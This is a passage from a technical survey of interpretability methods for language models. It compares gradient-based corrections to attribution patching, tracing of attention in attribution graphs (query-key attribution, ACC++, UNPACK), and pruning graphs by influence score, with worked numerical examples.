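In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) correct for a different problem, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that both hold the value 1, and ignores a third that holds 0. Its output is 1. Lowering the first position's attention score makes the softmax move weight to the second, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only if both scores are lowered.

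The gradient is small in this situation as well. If $s_j$ is the attention score for position $j$, $p_j$ is the resulting weight, and $g_j$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to that weight, then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = p_j \sum_{k} p_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

When all the attended positions contribute the same thing, $g_j - g_k$ is zero wherever $p_k$ is large, so the gradient estimate is almost zero. This agrees with activation patching, since exactly patching one of the scores would also have almost no effect. Edin and colleagues, however, want to estimate the effect of changing several scores together.

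Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) makes three changes to the backward pass. One change recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which spreads the attention more evenly. For example, if three attention weights are 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001, the last rises to about 0.022, and the gradient for the first two scores also rises. Another holds the normalisation divisor constant, as RelP does.

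The third change corrects double counting where two signals derived from the same input are multiplied. With an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5, the attention score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero changes the score by 180, but the gradient method estimates a change of 360 because it counts the full effect once through the query and again through the key. GIM halves the gradient at these multiplications. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this is crude for a component that affects mainly the query or mainly the key.

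GIM takes about as much compute as attribution patching. On a public benchmark of whole circuits, its average score was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for edge attribution patching. Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, but the temperature change contributed least to GIM's results. In a related test on input tokens, they removed GIM's three changes one at a time. Removing the temperature change usually made little difference, but removing either of the others usually made the results considerably worse.

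### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang instead add the quadratic term that attribution patching omits:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla M \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

The formula needs only the product of the Hessian $H$ with $d$, called a Hessian-vector product, so there is no need to compute the full Hessian, which would be far too large. Computing the gradient, taking its dot product with $d$, and differentiating the result gives this product with one more backward pass. On Pythia-410M, the whole procedure took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

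For large patches, the curvature at the starting point is a poor predictor of the curvature along the rest of the path. The multi-step form divides the patch into $K$ equal steps, recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the results. In theory, the bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of $K$. For the saturated head, five steps give −0.991, compared with only −0.21 for a single step.

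The single step reduced the average error for the five most important heads in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task that Zhang and Wang tried. The exception was indirect-object identification in Pythia-410M, where the error rose from 22% to 47% with one step but fell to 18% with five. The correction can thus do the most harm where the patches are large, which is also where attribution patching most needs correcting. In GPT-2 on the same task, the error fell from 18% to 12% with one step and to 3% with five, and one step was enough to recover all the true top 20 heads, including L4H11.

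Factual completion improved much less. In Gemma-2-2B, the error was 52% for attribution patching, 40.7% for the five-step correction and 40.6% for integrated gradients computed separately for each head. The last two methods agree closely with each other but poorly with exact patching, which is odd because both should converge on the exact effect as the number of steps grows. In Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, increasing the number of points from 10 to 35 did not lower the error of integrated gradients. Perhaps the exact and estimated versions intervened on slightly different things, in which case some of the error that Zhang and Wang attribute to the linear approximation has another source.

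There is also a catch in the low cost. Zhang and Wang describe extracting the corrections for all components from one Hessian-vector product. But if $d$ contains the changes to every component, the part of the product for component $i$ is

$$d_i^{\top} H_{ii}\, d_i + \sum_{j \neq i} d_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, d_j$$

Only the first term belongs in the correction for patching $i$ alone. The others are interactions with components that the patch should not change. One can compute each component's correction separately, but then the amount of computation grows with the number of components. Zhang and colleagues later randomly flipped the signs of the changes and averaged over many products, so that the interactions tend to cancel.

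### Guided-AP: measuring some of the errors

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses exact patching to measure the errors of some estimates, then uses those errors to correct the other estimates. It does not try to model the nonlinearity.

On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP sorts the components by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups, and exactly patches a random sample from each group. It adds the median error in the sample to every unchecked estimate, then uses its remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per MLP layer in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17–26% lower than when the same time was used to check only the largest estimates.

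The correction has to be based on a representative sample of components. When Zhang and colleagues used the components with the largest estimates instead, the correction raised the error in eight of nine settings.

Another version learns the average error of each component from earlier prompts on the same task. On factual completion, it reduced the error in the average effects of attention heads by 75–79% without any exact patching on the new prompts, but on indirect-object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%.

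Neither version is good at finding false negatives. The single-prompt version gives every unchecked component the same small correction, so a head with a badly underestimated effect remains hard to distinguish from the rest. The version that learns from earlier prompts could correct the estimate for such a head, but it uses its calibration patches on components with large estimates. On factual completion, it measured only 13–18% of the heads and left the others uncorrected.

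### The methods side by side

The percentage errors for single heads below again refer to the five most important heads.

| Method | Error it targets | Cost | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtP*, softmax repair | Saturated attention | Attribution patching plus less than two forward passes | Far fewer false negatives among attention components in Pythia-12B |
| AtP*, GradDrop | Effects that cancel | One backward pass per layer | Recovered some missed neurons in Pythia-12B |
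| Integrated gradients, per component | Curvature anywhere along the patch | About 10 forward and backward passes per component | GPT-2, indirect object: error fell from 18% to 3% |
| EAP-IG | Flat gradient on the original prompt | About 5 forward and backward passes for all edges | Circuits as faithful as plain gradients or better on six tasks |
| RelP | Distortion from normalisation and activation functions | Two forward passes, one backward | GPT-2 Large MLP outputs: correlation 0.956, against 0.006 |
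| GIM | Self-repair, normalisation and double counting | Two forward passes, one modified backward | Circuit benchmark: 2.13, against 0.93 for plain gradients |
| Hessian-vector, one step | Curvature at the starting point | One extra backward pass | Pythia-410M, indirect object: error rose from 22% to 47% |
| Hessian-vector, five steps | Curvature along the patch | 10 backward passes per component | Pythia-410M, indirect object: error fell from 22% to 18% |
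| Guided-AP | Errors that components or prompts share | 256 exact patches per layer in the single-prompt tests | Gemma-2-9B neurons: error 17–26% lower than with checking alone |

For someone worried about false negatives, the softmax repair is the most attractive first step because it takes little compute and targets a known cause of them. Integrated gradients or the multi-step correction can then re-estimate the effects of suspected false negatives, although for a single component an exact patch takes only one forward pass and has no approximation error.

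### Why the rankings conflict

GIM did best in Edin and colleagues' comparison of circuits. But when Zhang and Wang tested it on individual heads, it was significantly worse than uncorrected attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On indirect-object identification in GPT-2, its error was 55%, compared with 18% for the uncorrected estimates.

Both results can be right. In the example of the head that attends to two equivalent positions, patching either attention score alone has no effect, so an accurate estimate of each single effect is zero. A circuit built from these estimates would leave out both positions, and the head would stop working. GIM gives both substantial values, which are wrong as estimates of single effects but keep the right parts in the circuit.

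The benchmark results fit this explanation. Edin and colleagues report scores for circuits built from exact single-edge patches in three settings, and GIM scored clearly higher in two and slightly lower in the third. Zhang and Wang tested their five-step correction in six settings where GIM was also tested, and GIM's published scores are higher in five and level in the sixth. If the exact effects of single edges don't give the best circuits, we can't expect better estimates of those effects to do so.

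GIM's advantage also depends on the measure. The benchmark measure on which it does so well rewards strong task performance and ranks edges by signed scores, so a circuit can do better by leaving out components that hurt performance. On the benchmark's other measure, which penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour and ignores the signs, GIM was only about as good as EAP-IG.

Even for individual heads, whether GIM reduces the error depends on which heads are included. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that GIM lowered the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. On factual completion in the same model, it raised the error for the five most important heads from 69% to 75%. They also report that AtP* lowered the median only to 2.9%, but this is weak evidence about AtP* because they tested the outputs of heads, whereas its softmax correction applies to queries and keys.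 Their description of GradDrop also doesn't match the original procedure, which blocks one layer at a time.

Methods can also be judged by how closely their circuits agree with a known one. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest plain-gradient circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made indirect-object circuit recovered none of the model's performance. A circuit can fail because it lacks a few connections, even when the rest are correct.

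### How much the scores vary

Correcting the average bias of an estimate doesn't make it stable from one prompt to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this variation for edge attribution patching and EAP-IG. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge had a standard deviation of about half its mean across prompts for the same task. For the plain gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The approximation therefore adds to the variation already present in the exact effects.

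They then ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using 100 random resamples of each dataset, with some prompts repeated and others left out. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the edges found in either one. For circuits of equal size, about 72% of each circuit's edges also appear in the other. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 80%.

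The settings mattered even more. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how EAP-IG combined the scores and which replacement values it used reduced the overlap between the two circuits to 9%. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so neither was preferable on the faithfulness test.

Some of the most extreme figures are less informative than they look. On indirect-object identification, the circuits in that model had only 3 to 12 edges, so one or two changes could alter the overlap a lot. These circuits also disagreed with the full model on about 70% of inputs or more, so it isn't surprising that they differed from one another. The overlap also gives every edge equal weight, and Méloux and colleagues accept that a stable core of edges might exist even if the peripheral ones change. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable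 only if the average overlap between resamples is above 80%, but their own average result doesn't meet that standard.

### From single effects to joint effects

Suppose a researcher had a perfect list of the effects of patching each component alone. It would still not give the effect of patching two of them together. To second order, that is

$$\Delta_{12} \approx \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + d_1^{\top} H_{12}\, d_2$$

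where $H_{12}$ describes how a change in one component alters the effect of a change in the other. The last term appears in neither single effect. In the self-repair example, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are both zero, but changing both attention scores moves the head's output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients computed per component, the Hessian-vector correction and Guided-AP all estimate the effects of single components. Zhang and colleagues state that a low error on these effects doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit. GIM accounts for some joint effects, but it assumes that all interacting attention scores change together, and it still produces one number per component, which can't be right for every combination. Measuring the interactions directly soon becomes impractical, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and testing a circuit usually means ablating far more than two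 components at once.

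## Freezing attention and normalisation in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs hold attention and normalisation constant to avoid interaction terms between the sources of a feature's input, so they leave out every effect that works by changing attention or normalisation.

### How to calculate an edge

Ameisen and colleagues take the gradient of one feature's input and apply a stop-gradient to each nonlinear step. A stop-gradient makes the backward pass treat a value as a fixed number, so nothing earlier in the model gets credit for producing that value. They apply it to:

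- The outputs of the MLP layers. The transcoder features already stand in for these layers, so a gradient that also passed through the original MLPs would count the same effects twice. An effect that goes through a later MLP layer instead appears as two edges with another feature between them.
- The attention weights.
- The normalisation divisors.

The only remaining direct routes between two features are the residual stream and the OV circuits of attention heads. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a later target feature $t$ is

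$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight, the amount the target's input rises for each unit of the source's activation. It is "virtual" because the model doesn't store this number anywhere. It comes from the formula

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\, J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, e_t^{\top}$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that the target reads. The matrix $J$ describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's position and layer $\ell$ affects the stream at the target's position and layer, with the nonlinear steps frozen. It is a sum over all the paths between these two points. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through a head, which multiplies the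 vector by the attention weight and by $W_{OV}$.

Suppose a feature on the word "Digital" has an activation of 4, and the target is at the end of the prompt. One head gives "Digital" an attention weight of 0.6, and what it copies adds 0.5 to the target's input per unit of activation and attention. A second head gives "Digital" an attention weight of 0.2 and contributes −0.5 per unit. The virtual weight is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the edge is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. A reader can't tell from the edge alone that two heads were involved, or that their contributions had opposite signs.

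The target's pre-activation, its input before the activation threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The sum covers active features, token embeddings and error nodes. (Ameisen and colleagues print $w$ instead of $A$ here, apparently by mistake, since they describe the formula as a sum of edges.) One backward pass from each target gives all its incoming edges, so computation grows in proportion to the number of active features.

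### Exact sums and inexact predictions

These sums are exact on the recorded run. The virtual weights are also exact in the frozen model, so changing a source's activation by any amount $\delta$ changes the target's input by $\delta w_{s \to t}$ through their direct connection. Effects through other features depend on whether those features cross their thresholds.

The original model has no such guarantee. After a real change, the attention weights, normalisation divisors and error terms that the frozen model holds constant would change, and the MLP layers might not respond as the transcoder does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

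For attention, one can write down exactly what freezing omits. If a head gives weight $p_j$ to position $j$ and copies the value $v_j$ from there, then a change to its inputs changes its output by

$$\sum_j p_j\, \Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta p_j\, v_j + \sum_j \Delta p_j\, \Delta v_j$$

An edge in an attribution graph includes only the change in what an attention head copies. Attribution patching differentiates through the softmax, so it also estimates the change in where the head attends.

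The two methods also use different baselines. An edge uses the source's whole activation, which effectively compares it with zero, while attribution patching compares it with its activation on a second prompt. A feature that is equally active on both prompts therefore gets a score of zero from attribution patching, but it can have large edges in the graph for either prompt.

To see how much the second term can matter, suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a position whose value adds 5 to a logit, and 0.1 to a position whose value adds nothing. The head then adds 4.5 to the logit. A query-side feature contributes 3 to the first position's attention score relative to the second. Removing it lowers that relative score from 2.2 to −0.8 and the first position's attention weight from 0.9 to 0.31.

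| Method | Change in the logit from removing the query feature |
|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 0 |
| Gradient through the softmax | −1.35 |
| Recomputing the softmax | −2.95 |

The gradient accounts for less than half of the effect here, and would account for even less if the head were more saturated. An attribution with frozen attention omits the effect entirely, however steep the softmax is.

This loss is worth accepting because if the gradient passed through both queries and keys, the double counting that GIM corrects would return, and the contributions would no longer add up to the feature's input. With the attention weights frozen, the graph can attribute exactly what information moves between positions, though it doesn't explain why the head attends where it does.

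### What a fixed divisor hides

Freezing normalisation can hide a cause in a similar way. Suppose the residual stream is $(3, 4)$, normalisation divides it by its length, 5, and a later feature reads the first number, 0.6. The component that wrote the 4 has no edge to this feature because it added nothing to the first number. But without that component, the stream would be $(3, 0)$, with a length of 3, and the feature would read 1. The graph therefore omits the component's effect of lowering the feature by 0.4.

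The same example shows how predictions can have the right sign but the wrong size. If a researcher raises the first number from 3 to 30, the frozen model still divides by 5 and predicts a reading of 6. The real model divides by the new length, about 30.3, and gets 0.99.

In large models, a single feature is usually too small a part of the stream to change its length much. The problem is more serious when researchers amplify whole groups of features, or when many components together overwhelm an earlier signal. The second case may be routine. Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that the length of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer in several model families, and they saw the same growth in their own 18-layer model. One conjecture is that later layers write new information at a larger scale instead of erasing old information, so that the growing divisor shrinks the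 old. If so, a graph with fixed divisors can't identify the components that caused the earlier information to shrink.

Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the local replacement model and to the original, and compared the effects on later layers. The directions of the effects were fairly similar, but their sizes diverged badly over several layers, and the largest transcoders did worse. They had frozen attention in both models, so changes in attention can't explain the divergence. They suspect the missing normalisation, which seems plausible given the arithmetic above, although transcoder errors also compound from layer to layer.

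Fixed divisors can give better estimates than a full gradient, as RelP's results for the residual stream show. But RelP's tests swapped activations between similar prompts, so the stream probably had about the same length in both. Amplifying a feature to many times its normal value is a harder test of fixed divisors.

### Why "Sally" follows "Aunt"

Some of the clearest failures of frozen attention involve induction, in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally".

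Researchers had already worked out how small two-layer models do this. A head in the first layer copies information about each word to the position after it, so the position of "Sally" also records that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a head in the second layer uses that record to attend to "Sally" and copies the name into the output.

The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from features for "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output itself. These edges correctly show that the model copied the name from earlier in the text, but the graph does not explain why the model attended to that name rather than to another word.

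A graph could still include an edge from the first "Aunt" to a feature at "Sally" that records the previous word, because a head moves that information through its OV circuit. That feature helps to produce the answer by matching a query, but a graph built with frozen attention has no edge for this step. If a feature has no other route to the output, its influence score is zero. Keeping more nodes when pruning wouldn't restore the missing edge, because the unpruned graph doesn't contain it either.

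### How the model chose option B

The graph for a multiple-choice question has a more serious gap. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answered "B". The graph traces this answer to the token "B" and to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but it does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

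All of the reasoning is missing here, whereas with induction a reader who knows the earlier research can guess the missing steps. The researchers investigated manually and found three features that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these were important to the answer. They proposed that the model attends from the final position to a token with a "correct answer" feature, in this case 1945, and retrieves the letter attached to it. But they acknowledged that much of this was conjecture, and that the model might instead use some kind of label to link each letter to its option.

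Ameisen and colleagues found many other prompts for which frozen attention made the graphs essentially useless. They chose their published case studies partly because attention was not central to them, so graphs probably explain answers less often than those examples suggest.

### Splitting an attention score among pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to fill this gap. Before the softmax, the attention score between a query position $i$ and a key position $j$ is, up to a constant scale,

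$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual streams at the two positions. Each stream is a sum of features, plus a bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

$$\sum_m \sum_n a_m\, b_n \left(f_m W_{QK} f_n^{\top}\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $f_m$ is a feature's direction, and $a_m$ and $b_n$ are activations at the query and key positions. Each term is the amount that one pair of features adds to or subtracts from the score. The terms sum exactly to the score if the normalisation step is again linearised.

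The disadvantage is the number of pairs. With about 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs for just one query position and one key position. Computing these terms is fairly easy, but nobody can read them all, so Kamath and colleagues sort them by size and inspect the largest.

A researcher also needs to know which heads to inspect, but edges in the original graphs don't show this because each one adds up every path between two features. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path that crosses five layers can use any one head or none at each layer, which gives $13^5$, or over 370,000, combinations before counting the positions it passes through.

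Kamath and colleagues avoid this by inserting features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input from a small number of features, and train one on the residual stream at each layer. The part of an edge that passes through head $h$ is then

$$a_s\, a_t \left(f_s W_{OV}^{h} f_t^{\top}\right) p^{h}$$

where $p^h$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. They call this the head loading.

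With this solution, edges through MLP layers become ordinary gradient estimates, which may hold only very close to the original activations. This is because a sparse autoencoder only describes the stream before and after an MLP layer, while a transcoder replaces the layer with features whose inputs are linear. *DifFRACT* compared the two at three depths of an image-generating model and found that transcoders matched or slightly outperformed autoencoders at the same sparsity, so transcoders aren't inherently worse at reconstruction. Kamath and colleagues chose autoencoders because their alternatives accumulated errors across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

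### Results for the two failures

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovers both steps of induction. In the first step, features for first names on the query side match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side, so the position of "Sally" attends to the title before it. In the second step, the heads that copy "Sally" select for names in general and, at the same time, for names of aunts and uncles in particular.

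Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features only where they entered the attention scores of the relevant heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". This is good evidence because the intervention didn't change what those heads copied. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all the heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others, which had apparently been compensating.

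For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads respond to the "correct answer" features on the key side. They tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. Experiments that suppressed these features on option B and added them to A or C supported this account.

The method only partly answers the original question. It shows much more clearly how the model found the option marked as correct, but not how the model determined which option to mark. The "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but error nodes obscure how the model combines them.

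Another experiment shows that a graph can mislead even when it includes the right sources. Claude 3.5 Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, and no clear difference between the sources explains the different answers. The difference is mainly in the heads that carry the information. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads also helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

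These are detailed studies of a few prompts, so they don't show how often the method succeeds. The method also explains attention scores, not attention weights. A pair of features that adds 2 to the score of every position would appear as a large contribution at each position, but the softmax cancels it, so it has no effect on where the head attends. To understand the weights, a researcher must compare positions by hand. Kamath and colleagues also left the role of word order for later work, though an induction head may need word order to find the most recent match.

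Examining one head at a time may be a mistake. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary evidence in *Progress on Attention* that models spread a single attention behaviour over several heads. When they restricted each learned attention feature to one head, they typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy.

### Replacing the attention layers

Another option is to replace attention layers with more interpretable ones, much as transcoders replace MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) for this purpose. Using Lorsa and transcoders together, the researchers obtained a clear graph of induction in a two-layer model. They found little else of interest, which they attributed to the model's limited abilities.

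The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since applied this approach to Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate the resulting graphs, in which attention features have their own nodes. Each of these nodes lists the query features, key features and pairs that contributed most to its attention. People who can't train the replacement layers themselves can therefore use query–key attribution. However, a replacement layer can introduce mechanisms that the original model doesn't use.

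### ACC++: removing signals until attention moves

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces attention without a replacement model. Its method, ACC++, is based on an earlier one called attention-causal communication. ACC++ starts with a head that attends strongly from one position to another and looks for a small set of inputs whose removal would end that attention.

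First, it splits the head's $W_{QK}$ matrix into separate channels using a singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = \sum_r \sigma_r\, (x_i \cdot u_r)(x_j \cdot v_r)$$

Each channel compares one direction $u_r$ in the query position's stream with one direction $v_r$ in the key position's stream. A candidate signal is what one earlier head, MLP layer or embedding writes in one of these directions. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates on the query side (118 earlier components times 64 channels).

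ACC++ then ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight. Let $c_{mk}$ be the amount that candidate $m$ adds to the score of position $k$. Up to a constant, its effect on the weight of position $j$ is

$$\int_0^1 p_j(t) \left( c_{mj} - \sum_k p_k(t)\, c_{mk} \right) dt$$

where $p_k(t)$ are the attention weights after multiplying all the scores by $t$. The bracket compares what the candidate adds to position $j$ with what it adds to the others on average, so a candidate that raises every score equally gets zero. The path also begins at $t = 0$, where attention is evenly spread, which makes it less likely to miss a saturated head.

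Finally, ACC++ removes the highest-ranked candidates one at a time, recomputing the softmax after each, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. For indirect-object identification, Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 times the average weight, so it is about 0.17 if the head can attend to 15 tokens. The removed signals become edges in the graph, and ACC++ repeats the procedure for the earlier heads that wrote them. It does the same for key-side signals.

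The resulting graphs are much smaller than those of the earlier method. For indirect-object identification, the average number of edges fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. The graphs agreed with known circuits about as well as before, which suggests that many of the discarded edges were unnecessary.

### What ACC++ recovers

In GPT-2 small, ACC++ finds the kind of connection that frozen attention would leave out of the indirect-object circuit. On the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 6 in layer 8, an S-Inhibition Head, writes a matching signal at the final "to". A Name Mover Head then attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match, and copies the name.

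When the right answer is the first of the two names, the circuit uses similar components but finds the name differently. The same Name Mover Head receives different signals, related to repetition and parallel structure. GPT-2's circuits varied mainly with the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's varied more with the wording of the prompt. This is a good reason to trace attention on each prompt separately.

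Franco and colleagues also traced how Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The layer 17 MLP writes a signal at "is" that causes a head in the next layer to attend to geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and moves information about Austin to the end of the prompt. With frozen attention, a graph could show what this head copied from "Dallas", but not that the MLP caused the head to attend there.

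The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the signals themselves. One language model wrote each description, and another judged whether it fitted the contexts where the signal was strongest better than random contexts. By this fairly lenient test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The size of the graph depends on the threshold, which Franco and colleagues chose by a rule of thumb.

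More importantly, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. In the Dallas example, it identifies the layer that directed the head's attention but not the inputs that caused the layer to do this. The original attribution graphs have almost the opposite problem, since they follow effects through MLP layers but not through attention weights.

### Giving credit to queries and keys

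A method can treat attention weights as constants and still give credit to the queries and keys that produced them. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduces UNPACK, which keeps the recorded weights but divides each head's credit equally among its query, key and value inputs. It then passes the credit back to the components that supplied those inputs, including through MLP layers.

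On 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, UNPACK always found an S-Inhibition Head among the sources of the Name Mover Heads' queries, usually ranked first. UNPACK can therefore recover this connection from a single run, without patching or a trained replacement model.

The credit does not measure causal effect. Chen and colleagues found that components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not the prompt involved the task. They could distinguish these components from the known circuit only by comparing the results with those on matched control prompts, where most of the circuit's members appeared much less often. The equal division between queries, keys and values is a convention, but the results were stable under other choices.

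| Method | Attention weights | MLP layers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attribution graph | Constant, with no credit to queries or keys | Linear edges between transcoder features | Why a head attends where it does |
| Query–key attribution | Splits the scores among pairs of features | Gradient estimates between layers | Competition between positions, and inputs hidden by error nodes |
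| ACC++ | Recomputes the softmax while removing signals | Counts their outputs but doesn't trace their inputs | What caused an MLP layer to write a signal |
| UNPACK | Constant, with equal credit to queries, keys and values | Passes credit back through neurons | Whether a component with high credit is necessary |

These methods make induction and the indirect-object circuit fairly easy to trace, because both mostly involve heads finding and moving information. The multiple-choice question is harder because the model must also recall a fact. If an MLP layer marks 1945 as correct, ACC++ would stop at that layer, while query–key attribution has already run into error nodes at about the same point. A full explanation would require tracing both attention and MLP layers, with errors small enough for the trace to reach the recalled fact.

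## Pruning a graph by influence score

Even without the effects of attention weights, an attribution graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, far too many to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore score every node by how much of the output traces back to it, keep the highest-scoring nodes, and then prune the remaining edges in a similar way.

### How the score works

The algorithm first takes the absolute value of every edge weight, so an edge that suppresses its target counts as much as an equally large one that promotes it. It then divides each weight by the total for all the edges into the same target:

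$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{r} |A_{r \to t}|}$$

The matrix entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$, and the shares for each target sum to 1.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If an output gets 60% of its input from a feature, and the feature gets half of its input from a token, that path has a strength of 0.3. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, multiplying again gives the three-edge paths, and so on. The sum over all lengths is

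$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series stops after finitely many terms because edges only run forward through the model. A node's influence score is then its total path strength to the outputs, weighted by the probability $p_o$ that the model gives to each output $o$:

$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_o p_o\, B_{os}$$

For a single output, a node's influence score is the probability that a random walk backward from the output passes through that node. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, choosing each with a probability equal to its share. The walk ends when it reaches a token or error node, since these have no inputs.

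When there are several outputs, the weighting favours nodes that affect the likely ones. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.05, a feature that supplies all of the second token's input and none of the first's has a score of 0.05.

### A worked example

Suppose a single output receives contributions of 6, 3 and 1 from features A, B and C, so their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Feature A draws equally on tokens e1 and e2, B draws only on e2, and C only on e3. For simplicity, assume the output has a probability of 1.

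| Node | Calculation | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6/10 | 0.6 | 30% |
| e2 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 | 0.6 | 60% |
| B | 3/10 | 0.3 | 75% |
| e1 | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 | 90% |
| C | 1/10 | 0.1 | 95% |
| e3 | 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 | 100% |

The scores add up to 2 because every path back from the output passes through two nodes, a feature and a token. An 80% threshold is therefore 80% of this total, or 1.6, and doesn't mean that the graph accounts for 80% of the output's logit.

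Both C and e3 come after the 80% mark, so the algorithm deletes them, and the path from e3 to the output disappears. A reader of the pruned graph would see no sign that the third token contributed anything. If a program always displays the prompt's tokens, e3 would still appear, but with no connection to the output.

The ranking also depends on how finely the transcoder divides concepts. Suppose it had learned 12 narrow features in place of A, each contributing 0.5 to the output and drawing equally on e1 and e2. Each would have an influence of 0.05, half that of C. The top 80% would now consist of the tokens e1, e2 and e3, features B and C, and only four of the 12 narrow features. The path from e3 would now survive pruning, even though its strength and the information reaching the output are unchanged.

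This kind of splitting does happen. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders also tended to have less general features. Pruning therefore disadvantages a mechanism split among many features relative to one represented by a single feature.

### Where the cut falls

A natural reading of "80% of the influence" is the smallest set of top nodes that together account for at least 80%. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* states the rule this way. In the example, that set is A, e2, B and e1, which account for 90%.

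The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published stops one node earlier. It keeps a node only if the running share is at or below the threshold, so it keeps A, e2 and B, whose combined share is 75%, and drops e1. B and e1 have equal scores, so which one it keeps depends on how the program sorts ties. For edges, the same pseudocode keeps the edge that crosses the threshold and any edges tied with it. One node rarely matters in a graph with hundreds, but it can matter in a small graph or when a single node has a large score.

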